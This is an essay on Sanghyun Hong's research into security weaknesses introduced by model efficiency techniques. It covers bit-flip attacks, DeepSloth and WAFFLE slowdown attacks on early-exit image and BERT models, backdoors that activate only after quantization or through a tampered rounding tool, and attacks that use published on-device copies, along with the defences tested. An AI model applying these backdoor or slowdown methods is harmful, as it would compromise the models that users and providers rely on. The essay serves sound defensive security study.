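# Sanghyun Hong's argument that model efficiency techniques open new attack surfaces

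## What Hong argues, and the techniques it concerns

Sanghyun Hong is a computer security researcher who studies how attackers can exploit neural networks that engineers have made more efficient. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Large networks have so many parameters, and do so much arithmetic on each input, that they need a lot of memory, time and energy to run. Engineers have therefore developed efficiency techniques, which reduce the memory, time or energy a trained model needs while keeping most of its accuracy. Hong argues that these techniques also create new ways to attack the models.

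Hong states the argument most plainly in *Great Haste Makes Great Waste*, the abstract of a seminar talk. Most work on efficient deep learning, Hong writes, concentrates on "hastiness", or how quickly and with how little computation a model reaches correct predictions, and overlooks security weaknesses that can "waste" the practicality of the methods. Hong gives two examples. A model's supplier can prepare it to misbehave only after the user compresses it, and someone who just sends images to a model can alter them imperceptibly so that the efficiency gains disappear. Hong closes by asking the audience to examine efficient practices "with an adversarial lens".

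Hong is an assistant professor of computer science at Oregon State University and directs its Secure-AI Systems Laboratory. Hong earned a doctorate at the University of Maryland under the security researcher Tudor Dumitraș. According to Oregon State University's *Advancing hardware-software codesign for AI-enabled systems*, the laboratory also works on efficient algorithms, and one of its aims is to make computational savings persist under attack.

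### The techniques

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. A full-precision model is the model as its maker trained and released it, and it normally keeps each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number. Quantization replaces these with integers of 8 or even 4 bits. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, so if the parameters in one layer run from −1 to 1, each is rounded to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values and changes by no more than about 0.004. At 8 bits, the parameters take a quarter of the storage. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) write in *Qu-ANTI-zation* that integer operations also run three to five times faster than floating-point ones. Quantization does not always reduce accuracy. In their tests, an ordinary image classifier, ResNet18, correctly labelled 93.6% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection both at full precision and at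 8 bits, but only 84.7% at 4 bits. Users often quantize a model themselves after downloading it, with tools included in popular programming frameworks.

Pruning removes connections or parts of a model that contribute little to its output, which saves storage and can reduce computation. The idea goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues deleted 60% of a network's parameters without losing accuracy. Hong writes in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that later methods remove up to 90%.

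An early exit is a point inside a model where computation can stop if the model is confident enough in its prediction. A conventional network passes every image through all its layers, even when the image is easy to classify. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six small classifiers to a network, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the full computation. Each assigns a probability to every possible label. If the highest probability exceeds a preset threshold, computation stops and that label becomes the answer; otherwise the image goes on to the next exit. The resulting multi-exit model needed less than half the usual computation on CIFAR-10, and less than three quarters on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. These savings are averages, so they depend on the images the model receives. The exits also increase storage because they add parameters;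 MobileNet, for example, grew from 3.4 million parameters to 11.2 million.

Efficiency techniques are often used for on-device deployment. A provider trains a large server model, which outsiders can only query, and then publishes a smaller version that runs on users' own hardware. The provider no longer pays for a server to answer each query, and users don't have to wait for the network. But the provider gives up some secrecy, because anyone who owns the device can inspect the model's parameters. Oregon State University reported that Google awarded Hong up to $60,000 in 2023 to study the security and privacy risks of publishing such models to devices like its Pixel phone.

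### Origins in hardware attacks

Quantization and pruning both rely on what researchers call graceful degradation, which means that changing a network's parameters slightly, or deleting the unimportant ones, reduces accuracy slowly if at all. Hong's first work on the subject, *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), looked for the limits of this tolerance by flipping single bits in the stored parameters of 19 image classifiers and measuring the accuracy that remained.

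A single bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store floating-point numbers. Each 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The number 0.15625, for example, is stored as 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping a bit in the middle of the digits changes the value in the sixth decimal place. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a 38-digit number that can dominate everything the later layers compute. Earlier studies of random errors had mostly obscured such cases by averaging their results.

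Hong and colleagues counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. By that test, 40% to 50% of the parameters in most of the models were vulnerable, and all 19 models had at least one bit that, when flipped, removed over 90% of the model's accuracy. The figures for the largest networks are estimates based on a sample of 20,000 parameters in each, with only the most dangerous bit tested. The team sampled because an exhaustive check of one of these networks, with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days.

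An attacker also needs a way to flip bits in someone else's memory, such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in the row between them. Hong, Frigo and colleagues presented simulations of this attack at a 2019 security conference, using a catalogue of the weak bits in 12 kinds of memory. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could not choose where the flips landed. Even so, 62% of the runs, each with up to 300 attempted flips, lowered accuracy by more than a tenth. That share ranged from 4% on the sturdiest memory to 96% on the weakest.

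This work used full-precision models, so it did not attack an efficiency technique, but it concerned an assumption that such techniques share, which is that models degrade gracefully. Hong and colleagues already outline the later argument in their slides. They list pruning and quantization among the techniques that rely on graceful degradation, object that earlier tests covered only the best or average case, and urge researchers to re-examine such techniques "with security lens".

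The same study also found a case in which an efficiency technique removed most of a weakness. On models that read handwritten digits, lowering the precision of the parameters cut the vulnerable share from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. Small integers have no exponent, so a flipped bit cannot turn one into a 38-digit number. Hong later listed 8-bit quantization among the possible defences against bit-flips. However, the 2019 team warned that low precision would not stop practical hardware attacks in general and often meant retraining the model from scratch.

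Early exits have a similarly mixed history, and Hong helped design the ones that later came under attack. Others had built early exits before, but Kaya and colleagues found a way to add them to already trained networks. They were studying what they called overthinking. A network often reaches the right label at an early layer but keeps computing, which wastes effort and sometimes turns the right label into a wrong one. On some networks, the correct label appeared early for up to 95% of images, and up to half of the images that ended up misclassified had been labelled correctly at an earlier layer. Stopping sooner also weakened a backdoor attack, in which a model has hidden behaviour that it shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Early exits raised a backdoored classifier's accuracy on triggered images from 12% to 84%. By 2020, Hong and Kaya were looking for inputs that would keep a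 model with early exits from using them at all.

Hong's doctoral dissertation, *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective* (2021), supplied a framework for these projects. Hong objects that most earlier research treats a neural network as an isolated mathematical concept. The dissertation treats it as a program on a real computer, with memory that an attacker can corrupt and a processor cache that an attacker can watch. Hong then asks whether the program survives faults, keeps information secret and runs efficiently, as people expect of any sound system. The bit-flip experiments concern faults. On secrecy, Hong and co-authors showed that an attacker who shares a machine with the victim can work out the network's design by timing the victim's use of the cache, and they reconstructed two designs without error. On efficiency, Hong concludes that the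 savings of multi-exit models are "a house of cards" under attack.

Only this last part is about an efficiency technique. The chapter on faults attributes the vulnerability to inefficiency, because networks carry more parameters than they need. The argument about efficiency is therefore one part of the dissertation's broader thesis that the way neural networks compute exposes them to attacks which ordinary software withstands better.

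### What can go wrong, and for whom

The harms that Hong and co-authors describe differ in what the attacker must control and who suffers, and each needs its own evidence.

In a quantization-activated attack, a model behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes it. The attacker is the supplier, who trains the model so that the small rounding errors of quantization cause misbehaviour, such as a collapse in accuracy or a backdoor. The victim unknowingly triggers the attack by quantizing the model, which the instructions for any framework recommend. The attack requires malicious training, so it does not imply that quantizing an honestly trained model is dangerous.

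In a slowdown attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and sends it altered inputs that make it do more computation than it otherwise would. The answers can still be correct. If the inputs trigger none of the early exits, the model does roughly as much work as it would have done without them. This harms an owner who was counting on the savings, such as one who put the early layers on a small device and the rest on a distant server, but an owner with computing power to spare would hardly notice.

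When a provider publishes a compressed copy of its server model to users' devices, an attacker can use the copy to attack the server model. The attacker uses the copy's parameters to find inputs that fool it, then tries them on the server model, hoping that two models with a common origin make the same mistakes. The people at risk may never have used the compressed model, and the provider cannot take back the copies already on users' phones.

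### What Hong states outright

Hong says directly in the abstract of *Great Haste Makes Great Waste* that efficiency techniques bring security weaknesses with them. In another talk, *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, Hong promises to show how "brittle" the savings from efficient deep learning are under attack.

One can also infer from the papers that engineers must judge security on the model as deployed, after quantization, pruning or the addition of exits, because tests on the original are not enough. Hong comes close to saying this more than once. Hong's dissertation puts the security of the whole system ahead of the security of any single component. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong and colleagues point out that earlier studies of tampered models assumed the victim would use the model without compressing it. Hong told Oregon State University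 in 2023 that the Google project would design defences for "the safe, efficient deployment of models on edge", meaning on phones and other local devices.

These remarks don't fully support the claim about deployed models. In the dissertation, the whole system is a network together with its hardware and software, not one model before and after compression. The plan to look for new vulnerabilities doesn't specify which version of a model to test. The claim is best taken as an interpretation of the papers that Hong would probably accept, not as Hong's own statement.

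These two claims need different evidence. One working attack is enough to show that a technique can introduce a weakness. Showing that engineers must test the deployed version requires cases where testing the original gives the wrong result, either by missing a weakness or by finding one that the deployed version lacks. A model that carries a quantization-activated attack looks sound at full precision but fails once it is quantized. In the digit classifiers of 2019, half of the parameters were vulnerable to a single flipped bit at full precision, but almost none were at low precision. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that efficiency techniques weaken models, but it is a good reason to test the version that people will run.

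## Early exits: inputs that cancel the savings, 2020 to 2023

Because a multi-exit model's savings depend on its inputs, anyone who can alter the inputs can affect the savings. The University of Maryland group behind Shallow-Deep Networks noticed this while still developing them. Dumitraș recalled in TechTalks' *Machine learning security needs new perspectives and incentives* that they wondered whether an attacker "could force the system to overthink". This led to DeepSloth, a slowdown attack that Hong, Kaya and colleagues described in *A Panda?* (2020). In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify ILFO, published earlier in 2020, as the first attack on a network that adapts its computation to the input, but ILFO targeted networks that skip layers rather than stop early.

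### Why fooling a model does not slow it down

Shallow-Deep Networks stop at an exit when the highest label probability there passes a threshold. MSDNet, an architecture designed with exits from the start, stops when entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels, is low enough. A stricter threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but uses more computation. Hong and colleagues chose thresholds that saved as much computation as possible while giving up no more than 5% of the model's best accuracy.

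To compare models with different numbers of exits, they plotted the share of test images that had exited by each fraction of the model's full computation. The area under this curve is the model's efficacy. It equals one minus the average fraction of the full computation that an image uses, so an efficacy of 0.77 means that the average image needs about 23% of a full run.

An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how each pixel affects the model's output, shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction and repeats, keeping the total change too small to see. This usually makes the model confident in a wrong label. The model still stops early, because the right label isn't known in advance and an exit depends only on confidence. One version of the method, aimed at all the exits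 at once, cut a MobileNet's accuracy from 87% to 3% while raising its efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93, which means the model stopped earlier on the altered inputs than on the originals.

DeepSloth keeps the method and changes the target. It pushes every exit towards a uniform output, in which all labels are equally likely. With ten labels, each gets 10%. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change *v* to an image *x* that minimizes

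Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u), with no pixel value changed by more than 0.03,

where Fᵢ is the output of exit *i*, *u* is the uniform distribution and L (cross-entropy) measures how far apart the two are. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 3% of the range. A uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, which defeats both kinds of stopping rule.

Hong and colleagues tested this on three standard networks with added exits (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet) and on MSDNet, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker had the model's parameters. These are the efficacy scores on CIFAR-10:

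| Network | No attack | Separate change for each image | One change per class | One change for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| MobileNet | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MSDNet | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

When the attacker altered each image separately, the savings almost disappeared. The computation for an average image rose from about 23% of a full run to 99% on VGG-16, roughly four times as much, and from 11% to 94% on MSDNet. The attack was just as effective on Tiny ImageNet, where efficacy never exceeded 0.06.

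The basic attack also lowers accuracy, from 88% to 13% on VGG-16, which could reveal the attack. The attacker can avoid this by aiming for a nearly uniform output that slightly favours the correct label. That version left accuracy at 81% and efficacy at 0.02. If one company runs the model and another uses its answers, the company running it pays for the extra computation, and the other may not notice anything wrong.

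### The device-and-cloud example

Early exits are attractive for small devices because an engineer can split a model in two. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends an input to the remaining layers in the cloud only when the prediction at that exit has low confidence. Hong and colleagues estimated that sending an input to a nearby Amazon server and getting the answer takes about 11 ms. They then split an MSDNet at its first exit. On CIFAR-10, the device sent 5% of the images to the cloud, so the average delay was about 0.5 ms. Under attack, it sent 96%, and the average rose to about 11 ms, the same as with no model on the device. On Tiny ImageNet, the device already sent 67% of the images without an attack, for an average delay of 7.4 ms, and the attack raised that to 11 ms as well.

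The abstract says that the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5-5×". This range compares the delay added for the victim with the time taken to craft each altered image, about 2 ms on a fast graphics processor. The wording suggests a comparison with the victim's normal delay, but by that measure the slowdown was about twenty times on CIFAR-10 and one and a half times on Tiny ImageNet. Dumitraș repeated the abstract's wording to TechTalks, and it spread from there into later work. Gu and colleagues interpret the range correctly.

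Neither ratio measures the harm done. Gu and colleagues argue that whether a slowdown becomes a failure depends on the rest of the system, including how much spare time it has and how it handles late answers. Dumitraș's example was a monitor that calls for help when an elderly person has an accident. Ten extra milliseconds would hardly matter there. The load on the server seems more serious, since the server would receive about nineteen times as many images as its owner had planned for, provided the attacker could alter them all.

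### What the attacker needs

To alter someone else's images, an attacker needs computation and some form of access, such as control of the camera that supplies them. DeepSloth refines each image over 30 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the attacked layers, while the victim wastes less than one full pass. Hong and colleagues concede that this "might make this vulnerability unattractive", which is why they turned to the split model, where the victim loses more time to network delay than to computation. They did not compare their attack with an easier one. Some ordinary images already need the whole model, so an attacker who didn't care what the pictures showed could send those repeatedly.

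The attacker can also compute a single reusable change, in about two seconds from 250 images, and add it to every image. The reusable change is much weaker than one crafted for each image, and it barely slowed MSDNet (last column of the table). A separate change for each class works better, but then the attacker has to know what each image shows.

Most attackers would not have the victim's parameters either. They would have to train a substitute, craft images against it and hope that these also work on the real model. Images crafted on an MSDNet lowered the efficacy of a VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.63, but images crafted on a VGG-16 lowered that of an MSDNet only from 0.89 to 0.87. When both models were VGG-16s, the attack was stronger if the attacker had more of the victim's training data. Efficacy fell to 0.66 with a tenth of the data and to 0.45 with half. The images also worked on SkipNet,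 which skips layers and has no exits, cutting its savings from about 50% to 32%. So the weakness is probably not limited to exits, although an attacker without the parameters gets only part of the effect.

### The same idea on text

At Oregon State, Hong studied the same question in language models with a new group. In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) attacked models built on BERT, a text classifier with 110 million parameters and 12 layers, and on its smaller variant ALBERT. They tested three exit mechanisms. DeeBERT stops when entropy is low, PABEE stops when several exits in a row agree, and PastFuture combines the predictions so far with a guess at the later ones. They used seven tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, but did not try every mechanism on every task.

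Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so the WAFFLE attack replaces them with near-synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn to see which ones most affect the exits' confidence. Starting with those, it tries substitutes and keeps the ones that bring the exits' outputs closest to uniform, as long as the sentence stays similar in meaning by an automatic measure. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, efficacy fell from 0.35 to 0.10 for DeeBERT, from 0.31 to 0.06 for PABEE and from 0.50 to 0.07 for PastFuture.

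Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex mechanisms are more vulnerable, but their data only partly support this. PastFuture lost the most efficacy, but it also started with the most, and the main comparison ran DeeBERT on BERT and both PABEE and PastFuture on ALBERT. In a further test with all three on BERT, PastFuture lost about three quarters of its efficacy on one task and the others lost about two thirds, while PABEE lost the largest share on another task.

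The altered sentences are also easier to spot than the altered images. For example, "I'll work on it if I can" became "I'll task on it if me can". Among 100 of the most effective examples, 84 had a verb that disagreed with its subject. Running time also rose less than the efficacy scores suggest. DeeBERT's running time rose by 21% to 38% on five tasks. On QNLI it rose by 25%, while the drop in efficacy implies nearly 40% more computation.

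When the attacker lacked the victim's parameters, the attack's success depended on the underlying network. Text crafted against PABEE on BERT cut the efficacy of PastFuture on BERT from 0.50 to 0.29 on one task, but it lowered the efficacy of PABEE on ALBERT only from 0.22 to 0.21. A fixed trigger also reduced efficacy, by 9% when the word "unable" was put once in front of every film review and by 18% when it was put there three times.

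A group outside Hong's laboratory reached a similar result in the same year. In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked multi-exit versions of four BERT-type models, and Gu and colleagues reported a slowdown of up to five times.

### Defences and what they cost

The usual defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. It helped image models somewhat. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 in five ways, and efficacy under DeepSloth was between 0.32 and 0.44, compared with 0.01 for the undefended model. Four of the five models saved less on unaltered images, with efficacy falling from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61. The fifth, trained on DeepSloth's own images, kept an efficacy of 0.74 but was less resistant to some attacks on accuracy. All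 five lost about 16 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

The same defence failed outright on text. PABEE models trained this way had an efficacy of 0.04 before any attack. Attacks could not slow them much because the models had almost stopped using their early exits. Loosening the stopping rule restored the savings in one case, but that model was 53% accurate on a yes-or-no task.

Rewriting the input with ChatGPT worked much better. Coalson and colleagues pasted in altered sentences and asked, "Can you fix all of these?" On 50 sentences from one task, the average exit point fell back from 11.5 to 7.5 out of 12, and accuracy recovered from 54% to 66%. The grammar checker Grammarly made almost no difference.

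The defence uses far more computation than it saves. Coalson and colleagues suggest that a defender could run the rewriting in-house on Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with about 118 times as many parameters as BERT. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters, so just reading the sentence would take as much computation as a hundred or more full runs of BERT. In this example, the defence saves four of BERT's layers, a third of one run. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge this, calling such defences useless "from a pure runtime standpoint" and describing the test as exploratory. The test shows that the damage is reversible, but an owner who wants to save computation would do better to remove the exits.

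A defence for an efficient model has to add little computation. In *DefQ*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed quantizing the input image, not the model. Like the JPEG format, DefQ divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies and rounds these coarsely, which removes many small changes. They set the rounding steps by comparing clean images with DeepSloth's. Cameras already compress pictures in much the same way, so the defence should add almost no computation. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, DefQ raised efficacy under attack from 0.02 to 0.53 and accuracy from 13% to 72%, while clean images lost about two points of each. The recovery was smaller in the split setting, where about 55% of clean images left by the first three exits, none did under attack, and DefQ brought back 26%.

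DefQ shows that coarser numbers don't always help the attacker, but it provides little evidence about quantized models. It was also tested only against an attacker who did not know about it. Qiu and colleagues argue that rounding blocks the gradient calculation DeepSloth depends on. They mention that approximating the gradient is a known way around this and expect other defences to deal with it, but they did not test this.

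Off-the-shelf filters restore less efficacy than DefQ. Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025) retested DeepSloth on a ResNet-56 in *SoK*, a review presented at the USENIX Security conference. The attack lowered the network's efficacy from 0.54 to 0.01. JPEG compression raised it only to 0.08, and smoothing the image raised it to 0.33. DefQ had reached 0.44 on the same kind of network, probably because its designers fitted the rounding to this attack.

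The review classes DeepSloth and WAFFLE as attacks that increase the computation within a single run of a model. Other attacks in the same family make a model that writes text or captions run for more steps, or make an object detector report so many objects that the software processing its output falls behind. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) gives a general reason why the first kind works: if the amount of computation depends smoothly on the input, an attacker can steer it just as he can steer the predicted label.

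Newer defences still face the same trade-off. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) protects image models that save computation by discarding unimportant patches of each picture. An attack cut one model's savings from 31% to 12%. Resizing the picture at random, filtering it and compressing it restored the savings to 28%, but reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 83.5% to 76.5%.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues note that most of the evidence for these attacks comes from small datasets and attackers with full access to the model, and that no one has demonstrated them on a large production system. Kaya, who helped create both the exits and the attack on them, told TechTalks that researchers did not know whether any real attacker was interested in adversarial examples.

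## Quantized models and models published to devices, 2021 to 2023

The slowdown attacks alter only a model's inputs. Quantization creates an opportunity for an attacker who can alter the model itself before the victim gets it, because quantization rounds the model's parameters. Suppose it rounds every parameter to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A parameter of 0.24 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.3, so two values that differed by 0.02 now differ by 0.1. Two models can therefore have nearly the same parameters and behave alike at full precision, yet behave differently after quantization.

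Quantizing a model to 8 bits changes each parameter very little. Rounding can't change a single parameter as much as a flipped bit can, but it changes millions of them at once, and whoever trains the model can influence whether each one is rounded up or down.

Quantization rarely lowers a model's accuracy much by accident. Hong and colleagues made 40 noisy versions of AlexNet, an image classifier, and quantizing them lowered accuracy by little more than ten points at worst.

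### Training a model to fail once quantized

Engineers who plan to quantize a model often use quantization-aware training. They round the parameters during training, measure the errors that result and adjust the parameters to reduce them. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong and colleagues reversed the aim: a malicious supplier trains the model on two goals at once, normal behaviour at full precision and harmful behaviour once quantized. For the simplest attack, which ruins the model's accuracy, the supplier minimizes

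L(f(x), y) + λ Σ_b (5 − L(f_b(x), y))²,

where f is the full-precision model, f_b is the same model quantized to *b* bits, *y* is the correct label for image *x*, and λ sets the balance between the goals. L is again cross-entropy, here a measure of how wrong an answer is. A model that finds all ten labels equally likely scores about 2.3. The first term rewards a full-precision model that answers correctly, and the second rewards quantized versions whose error is close to 5, which is worse than guessing.

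This retraining took about 20 passes through the data, a tenth as many as the original training. On CIFAR-10, the tampered ResNet18 scored 93.2% at 32 bits and 10.0% at 8 bits, while a clean one stayed at 93.6%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a model that gave every picture the same label would score 10.0%. The damage was less severe on AlexNet, which still scored 22%.

A user who checks accuracy after quantizing would notice such a collapse, but narrower attacks are harder to catch. When quantized to 8 bits, one tampered ResNet18 mislabelled every picture in a chosen class but still labelled 92% of the others correctly.

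In a separate backdoor test, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the picture, meant to make the model give a label the attacker chose. On ResNet18, the trigger worked 11.3% of the time before 8-bit quantization and 99.2% after, while accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.4%. The 11.3% probably means the trigger did almost nothing before quantization, since a tenth of the test pictures belong to the chosen class anyway. The same attack failed on VGG16 at 8 bits, where the trigger's success rate rose only from 29% to 31%. The rate reached 96% at 4 bits, where rounding shifts the parameters further.

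An attacker who does not supply the model can also plant a backdoor through federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to a central server. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants, five of them malicious. Over about 350 rounds, the malicious changes raised the backdoor's success rate in the quantized model from 20% to 81%, while the rate at full precision stayed below 20%.

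Other groups reached similar results that year. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues had already hidden backdoors that appeared only after 8-bit quantization, and others that appeared only after pruning. Most of their attacks worked more than 90% of the time. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a dormant backdoor that becomes active under the default settings of TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two common tools for putting models on phones.

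Tian and colleagues also say explicitly what Hong's papers mostly imply, that engineers must run security tests on the model in the form they will use. They call this a simple defence, but it requires tests that work on quantized models, and Hong and colleagues point out that researchers built most backdoor detectors for full-precision ones. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) measures how much less effective those detectors are when the model is quantized.

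### Removing the attack

Hong and colleagues tried several ways of cleaning a tampered model. Training the whole model a little further on a small part of the original data (fine-tuning) removed the attack. ResNet18 then scored 93.4% at 8 bits, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 11%. Fine-tuning only the last layer, as users often do to adapt a model to a new task, did not remove the attack. Adding random noise as large as the rounding errors mostly failed too. At 8 bits it restored accuracy to 92%, but the backdoor still worked 98% of the time. At 4 bits it restored accuracy to only 13%.

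Using a different quantization method sometimes protects the model. Some methods use one step size for a whole layer, and others use a separate one for each filter, a group of parameters within the layer. A ResNet18 trained to fail with a single step size per layer kept its full 93.2% accuracy at 8 bits when each filter had its own. The attacker can get around this by training for separate step sizes, which worked against both kinds of method.

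Hong and colleagues also tested three methods that limit the influence of extreme values, but their figures for two of them conflict. In the main results at 8 bits, the backdoor survives ACIQ and mostly fails under OMSE, while in the appendix the results are reversed. They also contradict themselves on Hessian-based quantization, which accounts for how sensitive a model is to changes in its parameters. They write in their introduction that it provides "some resilience", but they found none in their experiment, where the tampered model scored 9% at 4 bits.

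Retraining was the only reliable remedy left. Hong and colleagues argue that it takes training data and a lot of computation, and that users who have both may not need to quantize a downloaded model, because they could train a low-precision one themselves. This argument works well against retraining from scratch but is weaker against the fine-tuning that worked, which used only a small part of the data and which many users could run on a model the size of ResNet18.

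Later defences do without retraining. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, use task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract the differences between two models' parameters. They quantize the model once, record how far each parameter moved, and shift it the other way before quantizing again:

δ = Q(W) − W, then W′ = W − αδ,

where W stands for the original parameters, Q(W) for the quantized ones and α for the strength of the correction. In the example above, 0.24 moved down by 0.04. If α is one half, the corrected value is 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. A parameter of 0.21 becomes 0.215 and still rounds to 0.2. The correction thus changes the rounding only for parameters near a boundary, and those are presumably the ones the attack depends on.

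On ResNet-18 at 8 bits, this cut the success of the *Qu-ANTI-zation* trigger from 98.24% to 0.14%, and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. It did less well on MobileNetV2 at 4 bits, where the trigger still worked 11% of the time, compared with about 1% under two methods from 2024 that change how the parameters are rounded or correct the outputs of each layer. There is also some doubt about how to choose α. Among the values that preserve enough accuracy, Yang and colleagues pick the one that suppresses the trigger best. Measuring this requires examples of the trigger, although they write that a defender needs none.

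### A malicious quantization tool

Yang and colleagues' defence does not cover attackers who control the quantization tool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, planted a backdoor in models trained without tampering by changing only the rounding code. For each parameter, their code calculates which rounding direction would strengthen the backdoor and which would better preserve accuracy. Where the two directions match, it rounds that way. Where they conflict, it chooses the backdoor's direction for a few parameters (3% of the conflicting ones in image models at 4 bits) that have a large effect on the backdoor and a small one on accuracy. It then rounds the rest to keep each layer's output close to the original.

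On CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, the backdoor worked 88% of the time on ResNet-18 and almost always on VGG-16, and accuracy was within a percentage point of ordinary quantization. At 8 bits, where quantization changes the weights less, the backdoor worked only 35% of the time on ResNet-18 and lowered accuracy by three points, but it still worked 99% of the time on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model.

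A model trained without tampering is safe to quantize only if nobody has tampered with the quantization tool either. This is a limited concern, because someone who can alter the software that processes a model has plenty of other ways to do damage. The rounding mainly helps an attacker hide the change, since no parameter moves by more than one quantization step. Chen and colleagues suggest that a user who keeps the original model could compare the two versions. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a parameter by more than half a step, so larger moves would be suspicious. They wouldn't prove an attack, because some legitimate methods also round parameters to a value other than the nearest one to preserve accuracy.

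### How a published copy exposes the server model

Quantization-activated attacks exploit a difference between a model and its compressed version. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), by Hong and the Google researchers Carlini and Kurakin, studied a harm that arises because the two versions are similar and that requires no malicious training. One of the paper's examples is a company that filters sexual images on its servers and also puts a small version of the filter on phones.

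Someone who wants to get an image past the server model normally has to use a black-box attack, which works without the model's parameters. The attacker submits slightly different versions of the image, watches how the model's confidence changes, and estimates which pixel changes would fool it. This takes many queries, and the company can limit them or ban the account. An attacker who has the phone's copy of the model can calculate promising changes directly and needs the server only to refine them.

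The study covers 19 pairs of server and on-device models and six techniques: quantization, pruning, small architectures designed by hand, small architectures found by automated search, distillation and "once-for-all" training. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. In once-for-all training, engineers train one large network from which they can later extract smaller ones. Hong and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in each test, changed no pixel by more than about 3% of its range, and gave up on an image after 4,000 queries. These are results for a ResNet50 server model on CIFAR-10:

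| Copy available to the attacker | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 14 | 100% |
| Pruned by about half | 15 | 100% |
| ResNet18, distilled from the server model | 752 | 85% |
| MobileNetV2, trained separately | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet, trained separately | 1,508 | 67% |
| Another ResNet50, trained separately | 864 | 82% |

The drop from 3,047 queries to 14 somewhat overstates the advantage of having the quantized copy, because the averages appear to count each failed attempt as the full 4,000 queries. If 72% of the attempts without a copy failed, those failures would contribute 2,880 to the average, and the successful attacks would have taken about 600 queries each. That is still about forty times as many as with the quantized copy, and most attacks without a copy failed.

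"No copy" may also be the wrong baseline, because an attacker with suitable data could train the separate ResNet50 in the last row without any help from the company. Compared with using that ResNet50, having a separately trained MobileNetV2 helps the attacker little, while having a quantized or pruned copy cuts the number of queries about sixtyfold. The danger comes from publishing a model so close to the server model, since an attacker who had the server model itself also needed 14 queries. Quantization doesn't make the server model weak, but it is an easy way to make a copy that is both small enough to publish and close enough to be useful.

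Similarity matters because these attacks use gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the model's error. If two models have similar gradients for the same picture, a change that fools one is likely to fool the other. Quantization and pruning keep most of the server model's parameters nearly intact, so they keep its gradients too. Separate training starts from different random values and produces different parameters, even on the same data.

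Hong and colleagues measured the similarity between the models' gradients with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. This measure predicted attack success better than comparisons of the models' outputs or internal features. The risk fell markedly once the similarity was below about 0.4.

This is a problem for providers, because the techniques that take the least computation also preserve the server model's behaviour best, and so expose it most. Networks extracted by once-for-all training need no retraining either, and attackers using those copies succeeded at least 98% of the time, with only 22 to 122 queries. More training protected the server model surprisingly little. After 200 further passes through the data, attackers using a full-size copy still succeeded in about 70 queries.

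### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tried the attack on two services that build models for customers. On Amazon SageMaker Edge, the on-device model was functionally the same as the server model, apart from quantization and the software used to run it. The attack succeeded almost every time, with fewer than 20 queries.

The copy made little difference to attacks on Google AutoML. With it, the query attack took 3,254 queries on average and succeeded 20% of the time, slightly worse than the 3,180 queries and 23% without it. A simpler attack, which crafts images on a substitute model and just submits them, worked slightly better with the copy than with other substitutes but was still weak.

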